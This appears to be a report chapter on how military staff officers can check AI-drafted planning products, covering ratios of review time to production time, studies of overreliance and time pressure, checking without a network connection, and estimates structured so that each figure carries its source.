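The same draft can contain a timeline that an officer could check in two minutes and a doubtful claim about enemy tanks. One way to compare such products is to divide the time and effort needed to check each one by the time and effort needed to make it without AI. If a coordination table takes 15 minutes to check and an hour to make by hand, the ratio is 0.25. At a ratio of 1, checking the draft takes as long as doing the work. Above 1, the officer would do better to ignore the draft and start again.

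### Review times for professional work

Nobody appears to have measured the ratio of checking time to production time for staff products, but there are figures for civilian work. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed AI attempts at 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts reported that the tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do by hand. Software recorded an average review time of 109 minutes, a ratio of 0.27.

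They used these times to estimate how much work a model saves. An expert asks for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time by hand and w the share of drafts that are good enough. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39% of the time, and its drafts took about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the figure rises to 1.39. With GPT-4o, whose drafts won only 12.5% of the time, one try made the expert slower than working without AI.

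Under this formula, trying the model once saves time only if w, the share of usable drafts, is greater than (M + R)/H, which is 28% for GPT-5. That threshold is the ratio of checking time to making time, plus a little for the model's own time. For a staff product with a ratio of 0.8, more than four in five drafts would have to be usable.

The assumption that failed drafts need a complete redo is harsh, since few officers would rewrite a whole estimate because of one wrong line. Lijo calculates that even if repairs took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6, because the expert still has to wait for each draft and review it. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that counts only the model's time. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models. Better drafts bring the speedup closer to the 3.6 limit,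 but only faster review can raise that limit much.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer figure that falls between the two original estimates. In recorded times for the same 220 tasks, experts with AI spent about 23% less time than experts without it, which makes them about 1.3 times as fast. These times include prompting, waiting, review and correction, so they don't give a new ratio for review alone. Using AI did not seem to make the experts' work worse. An AI judge found that the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted work.

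These numbers apply only loosely to a headquarters. Experts took 109 minutes to grade a piece of work, but they might need longer to find every error in it. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, though other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic. GDPval also excludes tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, special software or conversations with other people, so it did not time checks such as a supply officer's call to a battalion about an odd fuel report.

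### A ranking of staff products

The table ranks eight products from the lowest ratio to the highest. The ranking is based on reasoning about what each check requires, not on measurements, and neighboring products could easily change places. A synchronization matrix is a table showing what each unit should be doing at each stage of an operation.

| Rank | Product | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
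| 1 | Order formatting | Typing out an order takes hours, but an officer can compare its layout with the standard format at a glance |
| 2 | Timeline | The events have to be in a possible order and meet the division's deadlines, and a page or two shows both |
| 3 | Task extraction from a higher order | An officer can search the order for each listed task, but has to read all of it to find a missing one |
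| 4 | Synchronization matrix | Each entry is quick to compare with the plan, but any two units' entries may conflict |
| 5 | Fuel estimate | The arithmetic and rates take minutes to check, but the estimate takes little longer to make, and its running hours depend on other sections |
| 6 | Route analysis | Software can quickly measure a named route, but showing that it is open or the best may take a scout or a wide search |
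| 7 | Enemy order of battle | The officer needs recent images or reports, and may not have permission to see them |
| 8 | Enemy intent | Writing the paragraph takes an hour, but only the enemy's actions can settle whether it is right |

The fuel estimate involves simple arithmetic, but it ranks lower than might be expected because planning software already produces it quickly. A synchronization matrix takes longer to check, but it also takes far longer to build. Ten units form 45 pairs that could conflict at each stage, so an officer who reads one row at a time could approve every row and still miss two units using the same bridge.

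There is also a good deal of variation within each rank. The layout of an order may be perfect while a unit designation in it is wrong, as happened at Fort Polk. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of whether AI models give in to users who push wrong answers, treats verification cost as a property of a claim rather than of a task. In one of its logic puzzles, a single clue may disprove the claim that the Dane owns the dog, while disproving another claim may take several clues together. The study measures verification cost by the smallest number of clues that would disprove a claim. A supply estimate also contains claims with different verification costs, from truck counts to ammunition forecasts.

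### Thirty easy claims and ten hard ones

Suppose a report makes 40 claims. Thirty are easy to check and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, while ten are hard to check and each has a 20% chance. On average, the report would contain 0.9 errors among the easy claims and 2.0 among the hard ones, or 2.9 in total.

An officer who checks and corrects every easy claim has covered three quarters of the report but removed less than a third of the expected errors, leaving 2.0. If the errors are independent, this raises the chance that the report is completely correct from about 4% to 11%.

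The officer may well find nothing wrong, because all thirty easy claims will be right in about 40% of such reports. Thirty correct claims in a row are good evidence only about claims of the same kind, though they look like good evidence for the rest of the report. They would justify 95% confidence that the error rate for easy claims is below about 10%, but that limit doesn't apply to the hard claims, which are wrong twice as often as the easy ones.

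Finding no errors in the easy claims is evidence about the hard ones only if errors in both can have the same cause. For example, the model may have worked from last month's files. Suppose this happens in one draft in ten, and that in those drafts 21% of the easy claims and 65% of the hard ones are wrong. In the other nine drafts, 1% of the easy claims and 15% of the hard ones are wrong. The average error rates are still 3% and 20%, but checking the easy claims now gives the reviewer some evidence about how likely the hard ones are to be wrong.

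| Result of checking the 30 easy claims | Expected hard errors if causes are separate | Expected hard errors if old files can cause both |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet checked | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No errors | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Three errors | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Even with this strong common cause, a clean result on the easy checks lowers the expected number of errors by only 0.5, because it mostly rules out a problem that was already unlikely. Finding three errors is much more informative in this example. It is then about 70% likely that the model used the old files, and the officer should distrust the whole report.

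### How people choose what to check

People say they decide what to check mainly by what is at stake. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using largely open questions (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 2025). Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Those who verified selectively mentioned the consequences of a mistake, how much they knew about the subject, and whether the answer seemed odd.

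Such reports probably overstate how much people check. Some people who said they always verified answers also admitted to relying on the model's summaries without checking them. It is natural to leave a summary unchecked, since checking it properly means reading the document it was meant to replace.

Checking whatever seems odd has a more serious weakness, because it finds only errors that are visible in the draft. Lijo's AI reviewers, which could make between one and nine lookups per brief (nine was enough to check every figure), also did best with such errors. When a wrong figure came from another company, the same number appeared twice in the draft, and the reviewers caught 89% of these errors across all lookup limits. They caught between 44% and 67% of other kinds, such as figures from the wrong period.

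Other people avoid the problem by not using AI where its work is hard to check. In the interviews reported in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), 22 participants had stopped using AI for particular tasks while still using it for others, and some of them stopped even though the tool could have done the task. This is a sensible response to a high ratio, but an officer whose headquarters requires every product to go through AI doesn't have that option.

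*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied which claims people choose to check. The 22 participants received an article about the movie industry, the data behind it, and tools that included an automatic AI check and a chart builder. The researchers had planted six claims in the article: three true, two misleading, and one that the data could not settle. Participants could check whatever they liked, and on average they picked out 7.3 claims and gave a verdict on 6.0.

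Reviewers gave only 5 verdicts on the one claim that couldn't be settled from the data, compared with about 15 on each of the other five. This fits the idea that people skip claims they can't easily check, but the comparison includes only verdicts for which the automatic check had also run, so it may miss some. Because there was only one such claim, reviewers may also have skipped it for other reasons.

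The participants were right in 42 of 45 verdicts on the true claims but only 15 of 29 on the misleading ones. One claim caused most of those mistakes. It combined a correct statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating, with the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious stories. Anyone who charted the ratings would have confirmed the statistic, and may then have approved the conclusion too.

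Officers made a related mistake in a July 2025 game at the US Army War College. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that a team asked Donovan, a planning tool running GPT-4o, for a solution. The plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits, and the players noticed this only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." This is one anecdote about an old model, but it involved army staff officers and a flaw they could find only by comparing the plan with information outside it.

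### Prompts to check

Showing where a model is uncertain can influence these choices. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check answers by opening links or searching the internet. When each answer came with a single uncertainty rating, they ran searches to check 53% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones. The gap was smaller in the comparison group, which searched on 57% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones. The rating therefore seems to have directed some effort toward the errors, although people still didn't run searches on nearly half of them.

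Ordinary chatbot answers give readers less help with checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots. Of the answers assessed for sourcing, 31.9% referred to sources in general terms, but only 1.33% included a web address. Expressions of uncertainty were the only feature with a detectable link to checking, as distinct from challenging the answer, and the link was small. The logs don't include checks people made outside the chat, so they may miss much of what careful users do.

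### Whether trust spreads from easy claims to hard ones

No study appears to have tested directly whether correct easy claims in a model-written report make people check its hard claims less. The closest evidence comes from *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), which asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. The first 20 predictions were cases people usually felt sure about. Depending on the group, the AI agreed with the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Nobody learned whether the AI was right. Over the next ten predictions, people relied on the AI more if it had agreed with them more often.

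An officer could form the same impression from a draft that gets familiar facts right. But Lu and Yin's participants compared the AI with their own opinions, some of which were confidently wrong, and they had no way to look anything up. Older experiments with advisers had similar results. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), when people received no feedback, their reported trust depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right.

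In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the AI's overall accuracy before the last ten predictions, and people then relied mostly on that figure. Publishing a tool's overall error rate could therefore mislead officers about the hard claims. In the 40-claim report, the overall rate is about 7%, but the rate for the hard claims is 20%. An officer who applied the overall rate to the hard claims would expect fewer than one error among them instead of two.

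Success on easy questions may also earn an AI little trust. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people learn most from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. If officers think this way, thirty correct easy claims should impress them less than a few correct hard ones. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, did not find that errors on easy tasks reduced people's reliance on the AI significantly more than errors on hard tasks.

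People use one answer to judge whether another will be correct, and they do this less accurately for AI than for humans. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes a survey that collected nearly 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks. Participants saw whether a person or a language model had answered one question correctly, then predicted whether a related question would also be answered correctly. They predicted people's performance quite well and models' much less well. In a smaller comparison using chemistry and logic questions, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) found that when participants expected a correct answer, humans were more likely than models to give one.

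Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving officers reports with identical hard claims, planting errors among the easy claims in half the reports, and recording how many hard claims each officer checked.

### When it makes sense to check the easy claims first

Starting with the easy claims is often the most efficient use of an officer's time. Suppose 3% of easy claims and 20% of hard ones are wrong, and that checks find every error. If an easy claim takes one minute to check and a hard one takes 20, checking easy claims catches an average of 0.03 errors per minute, compared with 0.01 for hard claims. If all errors do equal harm, the officer should check the easy claims first unless the hard ones take less than about seven minutes each.

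Errors rarely do equal harm, though. A wrong briefing time may waste an hour, while a wrong location for the enemy's reserve could lead to the loss of a battalion. In this example, if an error in a hard claim does more than three times as much harm as one in an easy claim, the officer should start with the hard claims, even though they take 20 times as long to check.

Even where the easy claims should come first, an officer still has reason to go on to the hard ones. If every missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, as in the earlier supply example, checking the ten hard claims takes 200 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 2,000. An officer who stops after the easy claims prevents an expected loss of 900 minutes in half an hour but leaves the larger loss in place. Spending the whole review on the easy claims is right only if nobody can check the hard ones, as with much of an enemy estimate,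 and the report will then still go out with an expected two errors.

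## Checking under time pressure and without a connection

In the last example, it was worth spending 200 minutes on ten hard claims. A brigade with an operation in the morning may not have 200 minutes, and the reports and maps it needs for the check may be on a network that is down.

### One third of the time

In US Army practice, a headquarters uses a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to the units below it. If a division's order reaches a brigade 24 hours before an operation, the brigade should issue its own order within 8 hours. If its battalions and companies follow the same rule, each battalion takes 5 hours and 20 minutes of the remaining 16 hours, each company takes about three and a half hours, and the platoons get about seven.

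If the brigade spends two extra hours checking its order, the platoons have less time to scout the ground and rehearse. They lose a little under an hour if the battalions and companies shorten their own planning in proportion, and the full two hours if the battalions and companies don't shorten it at all.

Small units often have much less time than this. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, writes that Army schools typically give junior leaders four to eight hours to plan, but that a changed order in the field may leave them one or two.

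### A price on staff minutes

Lijo's formula treats a minute of the checker's time as equal to a minute that somebody else loses later. Near a deadline, the checker's minute may be worth more, because other people are waiting for the order. Lijo doesn't put a price on staff time, but the formula is easy to extend. If one staff minute is worth μ (mu) of the minutes a missed error wastes, the expected cost of checking for V minutes becomes

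μV + μqR + q(c − μR)e^(−V/κ)

and the break-even error rate becomes

q† = μκ/(c − μR)

The best checking time is still κ ln(q/q†), or zero if q is below q†. The table uses the earlier supply example, in which 10% of drafts are wrong, a repair takes 15 minutes and a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes.

| Price of a staff minute (μ) | Best check if errors take 10 minutes to find | Drafts that go out wrong | Best check if errors take 60 minutes to find | Drafts that go out wrong |
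|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 minutes | 1% | 30 minutes | 6% |
| 1.5 | 19 minutes | 2% | 5 minutes | 9% |
| 3 | 12 minutes | 3% | none | 10% |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 5% | none | 10% |
| 9 | none | 10% | none | 10% |

Tripling the value of a staff minute, measured in later minutes, roughly halves the time spent on the quick check and triples the number of errors that escape. The slow check stops being worthwhile once a staff minute is worth about 1.6 later minutes, and the quick check at about 8.7. A sensible officer in a hurry will therefore drop the slow checks first. These tend to cover claims about the enemy and the ground, so a rushed review will cover mostly claims that are easy to check, even if the officer chooses well.

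### When less checking is right

The right value of μ depends mainly on whether anyone is waiting. If a supply officer checks the fuel estimate while the plans officer is still writing the rest of the order, the check delays nobody and μ is close to 1. If the order is finished except for that check, every extra minute of checking takes a minute from each battalion. The same check can therefore be worth 23 minutes in the afternoon and 12 in the evening, which is a good reason to start it before the order is complete.

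Suppose the order is holding up the battalions and a minute of staff time now is worth three later. An officer who checks for 23 minutes instead of 12 uses extra staff time worth about 34 later minutes but prevents only about 20 minutes of expected harm. Stopping at 12 minutes is the right choice, even though the officer misses more errors.

Suppose instead that nobody is waiting, but the officer wants to finish before an evening briefing and acts as if the price were three. The headquarters saves about 12 minutes, including a little repair time. The units that act on the draft lose an average of about 21 minutes, so the shorter check moves work to them and increases it. This case looks much the same to the headquarters as one in which someone is waiting, because in both the staff finishes on time and the errors turn up later, somewhere else.

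Issuing an order early can also make its errors less harmful, because a battalion with time to plan may notice that its march time is wrong before any trucks leave. But if three battalions have to find the same mistake, three staffs do work that one could have done.

### Experiments with a clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how time pressure changes people's use of AI advice. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a list of rules to choose a medicine for each patient's symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named an intermediate symptom to support its choice, and participants could check this against the rules.

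In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers on the screen. Time pressure did not significantly increase overreliance, but people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 316 new people, who worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or with none. The recommended time on the timers was one minute per patient, but people could take longer.

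| Help from the AI | Time per patient, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers | Overreliance, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 and 44 seconds | 66% and 51% | – |
| Advice before the person's answer | 76 and 41 seconds | 77% and 74% | 41% and 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 and 55 seconds | 79% and 76% | 36% and 44% |

Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or inferior. It rose significantly for people who saw the advice first. A fourth group, which got a random mix of the three kinds of help, did not show the same rise.

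Accuracy fell only slightly in the groups with advice, and people without AI did far worse under pressure. If an inferior medicine counts as half a point, a person working at these speeds who saw the advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes and lose about 8. A person who answered before seeing the advice would earn about 17 and lose 5. Seeing the advice first is therefore better unless losing a point does more than about twice as much harm as earning one does good. In staff work it often would, since one missed linkup can undo the benefit of many correct march times.

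Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to overrely in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who overrelied most were right 55% of the time when they saw the advice first and 70% of the time when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way, and were faster when they saw the advice first. A staff could record which errors its officers miss and ask only those who miss the most to form their own estimate before opening the draft.

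### Later experiments and professionals

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tested professionals with a real AI. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12 without the countdown, and from 15 to 12 with it. But in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, the AI led an expert from the correct to the wrong side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 29 others it led an expert to the correct side. Half of the 38 new errors occurred with the countdown, so it did not make them more common.

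Errors may have been larger under time pressure. The mistaken estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but there were only 19 mistaken estimates in each condition and they varied widely, so chance could explain the gap. The evidence is firmer that the experts gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. More experienced experts gave it less weight. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper apparently from the same group, also found that pathologists depended more on AI advice under time pressure.

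Other experiments have produced mixed results. Swaroop and colleagues cite one in which people usually relied less on the AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider their answer after seeing it, perhaps because they had no time to change their minds. Stress can also make people reject good information. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

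Time pressure therefore doesn't always increase trust in a machine. The concern for a staff is that an officer who sees the draft first can finish sooner by agreeing with it, and most officers encounter AI drafts this way. None of these experiments measured how long officers spend checking estimates under a real deadline, and a ten-second countdown is a poor approximation of a long night of staff work.

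### Where the saved time goes

A faster draft should leave more time for checking, but the staff has to use it that way. In their Modern War Institute article, the Fort Polk captains write that the time AI saved became "cognitive time" for understanding the problem, picturing the fight and deciding which risks to accept. They also say that AI let them assess the quality of the plan instead of keeping its tables consistent. Both are good uses of an officer's time, but neither is the same as tracing a fuel rate to its source, and the captains don't say how many hours they spent on each.

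Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, offer some indirect evidence. They gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted town and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether the city should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Some could use a chatbot that had the documents, either throughout or only in the first or last third of the time. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about whether sources were trustworthy, and lost them for fabrications and other errors.

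| Access to the chatbot | Average score after 10 minutes | Average score after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People given 10 minutes did best if they had the chatbot from the start. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had it from the start tended to do worse than those who began alone, though the differences between individual groups were not statistically clear. The evidence is stronger that the extra 20 minutes helped people who began alone much more. Those who began with the chatbot opened hardly any more documents while writing and added almost no arguments beyond the ones it had given them.

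They had the time to look further and mostly didn't. But in the researchers' tests the chatbot made no errors about the documents, so they probably had little to catch. The scores also measured essay quality, not how many errors they found. An officer who knows that drafts contain invented phase lines has a better reason to go back to the sources.

Lijo summarizes two studies of professionals that suggest different conclusions. In the first, researchers gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 31 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those also given an introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The two groups with GPT-4 could have used the 7 to 12 minutes they saved to check their answers. Lijo notes that they may have trusted the model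 too much or seen little at stake in an experiment.

In the second study, physicians with GPT-4 took two minutes longer per case than those without it, and their reasoning scored 6.5% higher. Both studies used a model that is now several generations old. Together they suggest that people don't automatically spend saved time on checking. A commander who wants staff to do so may have to schedule the check before they fill the time with another product.

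### What disappears with the connection

More time doesn't help an officer who can't reach the information. The Modern War Institute article compares relying on commercial models hosted on distant servers to relying on water or fuel. A staff that loses its connection also loses those models and much of what it uses for checking. The table lists the main losses and some partial substitutes. The last column is a rough inference, since the real rates depend on the operation.

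| What the staff loses | What it can keep in the headquarters | How soon the copy may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Live reports of stocks | The last report and a forecast of use since then | Hours |
| Online map services | Stored maps and routing software | Years for hills, a day or less for bridges under attack |
| Intelligence databases | The last download that its computers are cleared to hold | Minutes or hours for moving units, years for equipment |
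| Experts elsewhere | Written guides and whoever is in the room | Varies with the subject |
| Models on distant servers | A smaller model on its own hardware | Months, though its information may be much older |

Planning factors are among the easiest references to keep, because they change slowly and take up little space. Reith and colleagues described OPLOG Planner, the Army's program for estimating supplies, as a standalone program in 2016. The Army released a new version each year, and users could enter their own changes between releases. A staff that installs the current version on a laptop before losing its connection can still check a draft's fuel rate.

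### Missing references and old ones

An officer with an old stock report may mistakenly believe that the fuel figure is confirmed, but without any report the officer would know that it isn't.

The company of 14 Bradleys from the supply example reports its fuel at 0600. The network then fails, and the vehicles burn about 1,000 gallons driving over rugged ground for the next four hours. A model then drafts an estimate using the 0600 report in its files. The officer finds that the draft matches the report exactly, but the report still includes the fuel the vehicles have burned.

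Subtracting the 1,000 gallons would probably bring the officer closer to the truth. But the new figure is a forecast, so comparing the draft with it tests whether the draft agrees with the officer's assumptions about the morning's driving. If the company stopped for two hours because of an ambush, both figures could be wrong.

An outdated reference can also turn a correct draft into a wrong one. Suppose the plans officer hears by radio that a bridge is down and mentions it while dictating the plan. The model routes the column around the bridge. Another officer then checks the draft against a stored map, sees a shorter road over the bridge and changes the route to use it. Without the map, the second officer would have had to ask why the column was taking the longer route.

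How far an officer can trust a copy depends on its age and how quickly the facts change. If 4% of the open routes in an area close each day and nobody repairs them, a five-day-old map will be wrong about 18% of the routes it shows as open, but still right about nearly every hill. An officer can use the map with confidence to check whether a ridge hides a road, but only as a first guess about whether trucks can use that road.

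### Models and simulations on local hardware

The captains argue that the Army needs hardened models that run inside the headquarters. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, so a staff could in principle work offline without falling far behind. Hardware is the harder limit, because a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and a top consumer graphics card holds 32 gigabytes. A model with 31 billion parameters would fit, but Gemma-4 31B is one of the models that misread contour maps with misleading labels.

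A weaker model is less of a problem if the staff can still check its work. In the supply example with quick checks and no time pressure, a model that is wrong in 20% of drafts instead of 10% needs about 7 more minutes of checking per draft, and the share of drafts that go out wrong stays at 1%.

Local hardware can also run tools that help with checking. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a planning prototype from West Point that runs without a language model on a single desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. It takes a plan from map software that the military already uses widely and plays it out in a combat simulator. In a second mode, still under development, software agents learn by trial and error in the simulator and recommend a plan. They gain points for killing enemy soldiers and moving toward them, and lose points for friendly deaths.

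Corbett began with a fight between two squads of about ten soldiers in a mock village at the National Training Center. In the first experiments, a simulated squad followed a route a leader had drawn. Corbett suggests that leaders could use such a simulation to estimate how long a movement will take, so an officer with no connection could compare that estimate with the march time in a draft.

The prototype is far from able to check a brigade's plan. The first version has no vehicles, artillery, aircraft or weather, and its squads don't send scouts ahead. The simulator also uses a stored copy of the terrain, so squads can still cross a bridge that collapsed yesterday. Corbett allows up to six hours for a result, since squads and platoons generally have only hours to plan, but training such agents can take days or weeks. Even six hours would be too slow for Perez's platoon leader, who has one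 or two hours, though simulating a finished plan doesn't require new training. Corbett plans to study later whether the tool saves leaders time and effort.

### When the model works and the checks do not

When the network fails, a local model keeps producing drafts as quickly as before and in the same confident prose, but the officer can no longer check them against stock reports, road closures and intelligence databases. The text may look the same whether or not the officer can check it.

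Suppose that without the network, staff can find only 40% of the errors in a supply draft. If 10% of drafts are wrong, staff time is given no extra weight, and a findable error takes an average of 10 minutes to find, the best checking time falls from 23 minutes to 14. About 7% of drafts then go out wrong instead of 1%. If the local model is wrong twice as often as the one it replaced, 13% go out wrong. The weaker model now does real damage, because more checking can't make up for errors that nobody in the headquarters can find.

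These figures also help the staff decide whether to wait for the connection. With the original model, the connection is worth about 50 minutes per draft, counting both checking time and later harm. If it will return soon and the harm to the battalions from waiting is less than that, the staff should hold the draft. Otherwise, they should send it and state what they couldn't confirm.

Writing the estimate by hand doesn't solve the problem, because the officer still has the same outdated stock report. But the officer knows which figures came from the report and which were guesses, and can tell a colleague who asks. Someone reading the model's draft may not be able to distinguish them.

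A staff could instead limit the model to work that its officers can still check. Order layouts, timelines and task lists ranked among the easiest products to check, and checking them requires nothing from outside the headquarters except a saved copy of the division's order. Much of this is the clerical work that the captains most recommend using AI for. Officers can only partly check fuel estimates, because the laptop holds the consumption rates but not the stock levels. A local model has no current information about where the enemy is, unless someone in the headquarters has just received a report.

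If the connection is intermittent and the staff gets ten minutes of contact, it should use that time to check facts that change quickly and could do serious harm if wrong, such as road closures and fuel levels. It can check planning factors offline on the laptop.

No experiment described here tested people in quite this position. Kahn and colleagues came close. In half of their trials, they hid one of the three features that identified an aircraft, so that participants could not verify the advice. But they excluded those trials when they measured how often cadets followed wrong advice, because they wanted cases in which people could have recognized that the advice was wrong.

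The captains advise units to find out which tools work with a poor connection and to rehearse planning without them. That would prepare a staff for losing the model. To prepare officers for a model that still works when they can't check its output, the exercise staff would have to leave it running, cut off the live reports and maps, plant some errors that officers could catch only with those sources, and record which drafts the officers still approve.

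## Writing estimates so that they are cheaper to check

Much of the work of checking a draft is finding out what it is based on. An officer who doubts a fuel total in a paragraph of prose first has to work out how many vehicles it covers, which rate the model used and how long the engines will run. The officer can then compare these with a report or a table.

A staff can remove much of the work of checking an estimate by having its drafting tool follow four rules. The tool separates facts, assumptions, calculations and judgments. It gives each fact a source and a date. It uses ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, to compute every figure. It also shows how the conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong. These rules put each claim next to its evidence, but they don't make the facts more accurate.

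### One estimate written twice

Suppose a model drafts this for a company with the same 14 Bradleys as in the supply example:

> The battalion can fuel Company B's attack tomorrow from its own stocks. The company's Bradleys will need a little over 2,500 gallons, including a sensible reserve, and the tankers hold 3,000, so fuel should not limit the plan even if the fighting lasts longer than expected.

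Here is the same estimate in the structured form, with invented sources:

| Type | Entry | Source, or who should confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Company B has 14 working Bradleys | Maintenance report, 0600 today |
| Fact | The battalion's tankers hold 3,000 gallons | Logistics status report, 0600 today |
| Fact | A Bradley burns 18 gallons an hour on rugged ground and 1.4 while idling | Planning factor table, March 2026 |
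| Assumption | Each Bradley moves for 8 hours and idles for 16 | Operations section |
| Calculation | 14 × (18 × 8 + 1.4 × 16) = 2,330 gallons, or 2,563 with a 10% reserve | Spreadsheet |
| Judgment | The tankers can reach the company during the attack | Intelligence section |
| Conclusion | The battalion has enough fuel, with 437 gallons to spare | The entries above |
| What would change it | Above 9.7 hours of movement, the stock no longer covers the reserve. Above 10.9 hours, it no longer covers the basic need. | Spreadsheet |

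According to the prose version, fuel would not limit the plan "even if the fighting lasts longer than expected," but the last row shows that less than two extra hours of movement would use up the spare fuel. The prose also leaves out that the tankers have to reach the company.

The next table shows how many steps a reviewer needs to check a draft. A step is finding a document, looking something up, doing a calculation, asking a colleague, or working out something the draft doesn't state.

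| What the reviewer checks | Steps with the prose | Steps with the structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Bradleys | 2 (find the report, read the count) | 1 (open the cited report) |
| Fuel in the tankers | 2 (find the report, read the stock) | 1 (open the cited report) |
| Consumption rates | 2 (find the table, work out which rates apply) | 1 (open the cited table) |
| Hours of movement | 2 (work out the assumption, ask operations) | 1 (ask operations) |
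| Total need | 2 (work out the reserve, calculate) | 1 (confirm that the formula uses the listed inputs) |
| Effect of a longer fight | 1 (recalculate) | 0 (the estimate gives the limits) |
| Access for the tankers | 2 (notice the issue, ask intelligence) | 1 (ask intelligence) |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

Another reviewer might count the steps differently. Halving the steps also doesn't halve the time, because both versions require two conversations, which probably take longest. If a conversation takes 10 minutes and every other step takes 2, the check falls from 42 minutes to 28.

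That is still worth having. If those were the average times to find an error in Lijo's supply example, the best checking time would be about 35 minutes in both cases. But the share of drafts that go out with an error would fall from about 4.3% to 2.8%, because the officer would be more likely to find an error in each minute of checking.

### Getting the right number into the text

Even when a spreadsheet does the arithmetic correctly, a language model can miscopy the result into its text. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a safeguard for organizations that publish statistics, such as the World Bank. The model tags each number with the identifier of a database record. Before the text appears on screen, an ordinary program compares each tagged number with its record and marks it as verified if they match. Numbers that have no tag or don't match stay unmarked. Only the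 program can add the mark, so the model can't make a number count as verified by typing a tick next to it.

The data's owner or the application's designer decides how close a match has to be. A medical dose might have to match exactly, while a growth rate could be rounded. A staff would have to choose this rule carefully, because if it allowed rounding to the nearest thousand gallons, Company B's need of 2,563 gallons could appear as a verified 3,000, and the estimate would no longer show the spare fuel.

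A real number attached to the wrong thing is a harder problem. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the most common fault in scientific papers written by AI agents that had run their own experiments. Team members tried to trace 211 reported results to the agents' files and succeeded with 158. Of the other 53, only 6 had no source. The remaining 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching entry in the files recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

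Searching the files for a number therefore catches few of these errors. In the team's two samples, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. It would also accept the 9,000 gallons that a model copied from last month's order, because that figure is in the order.

The team built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It works in three steps:

1. It finds entries in the result files that match the reported number after rounding.
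2. It scores how many words each entry's label shares with the text around the number.
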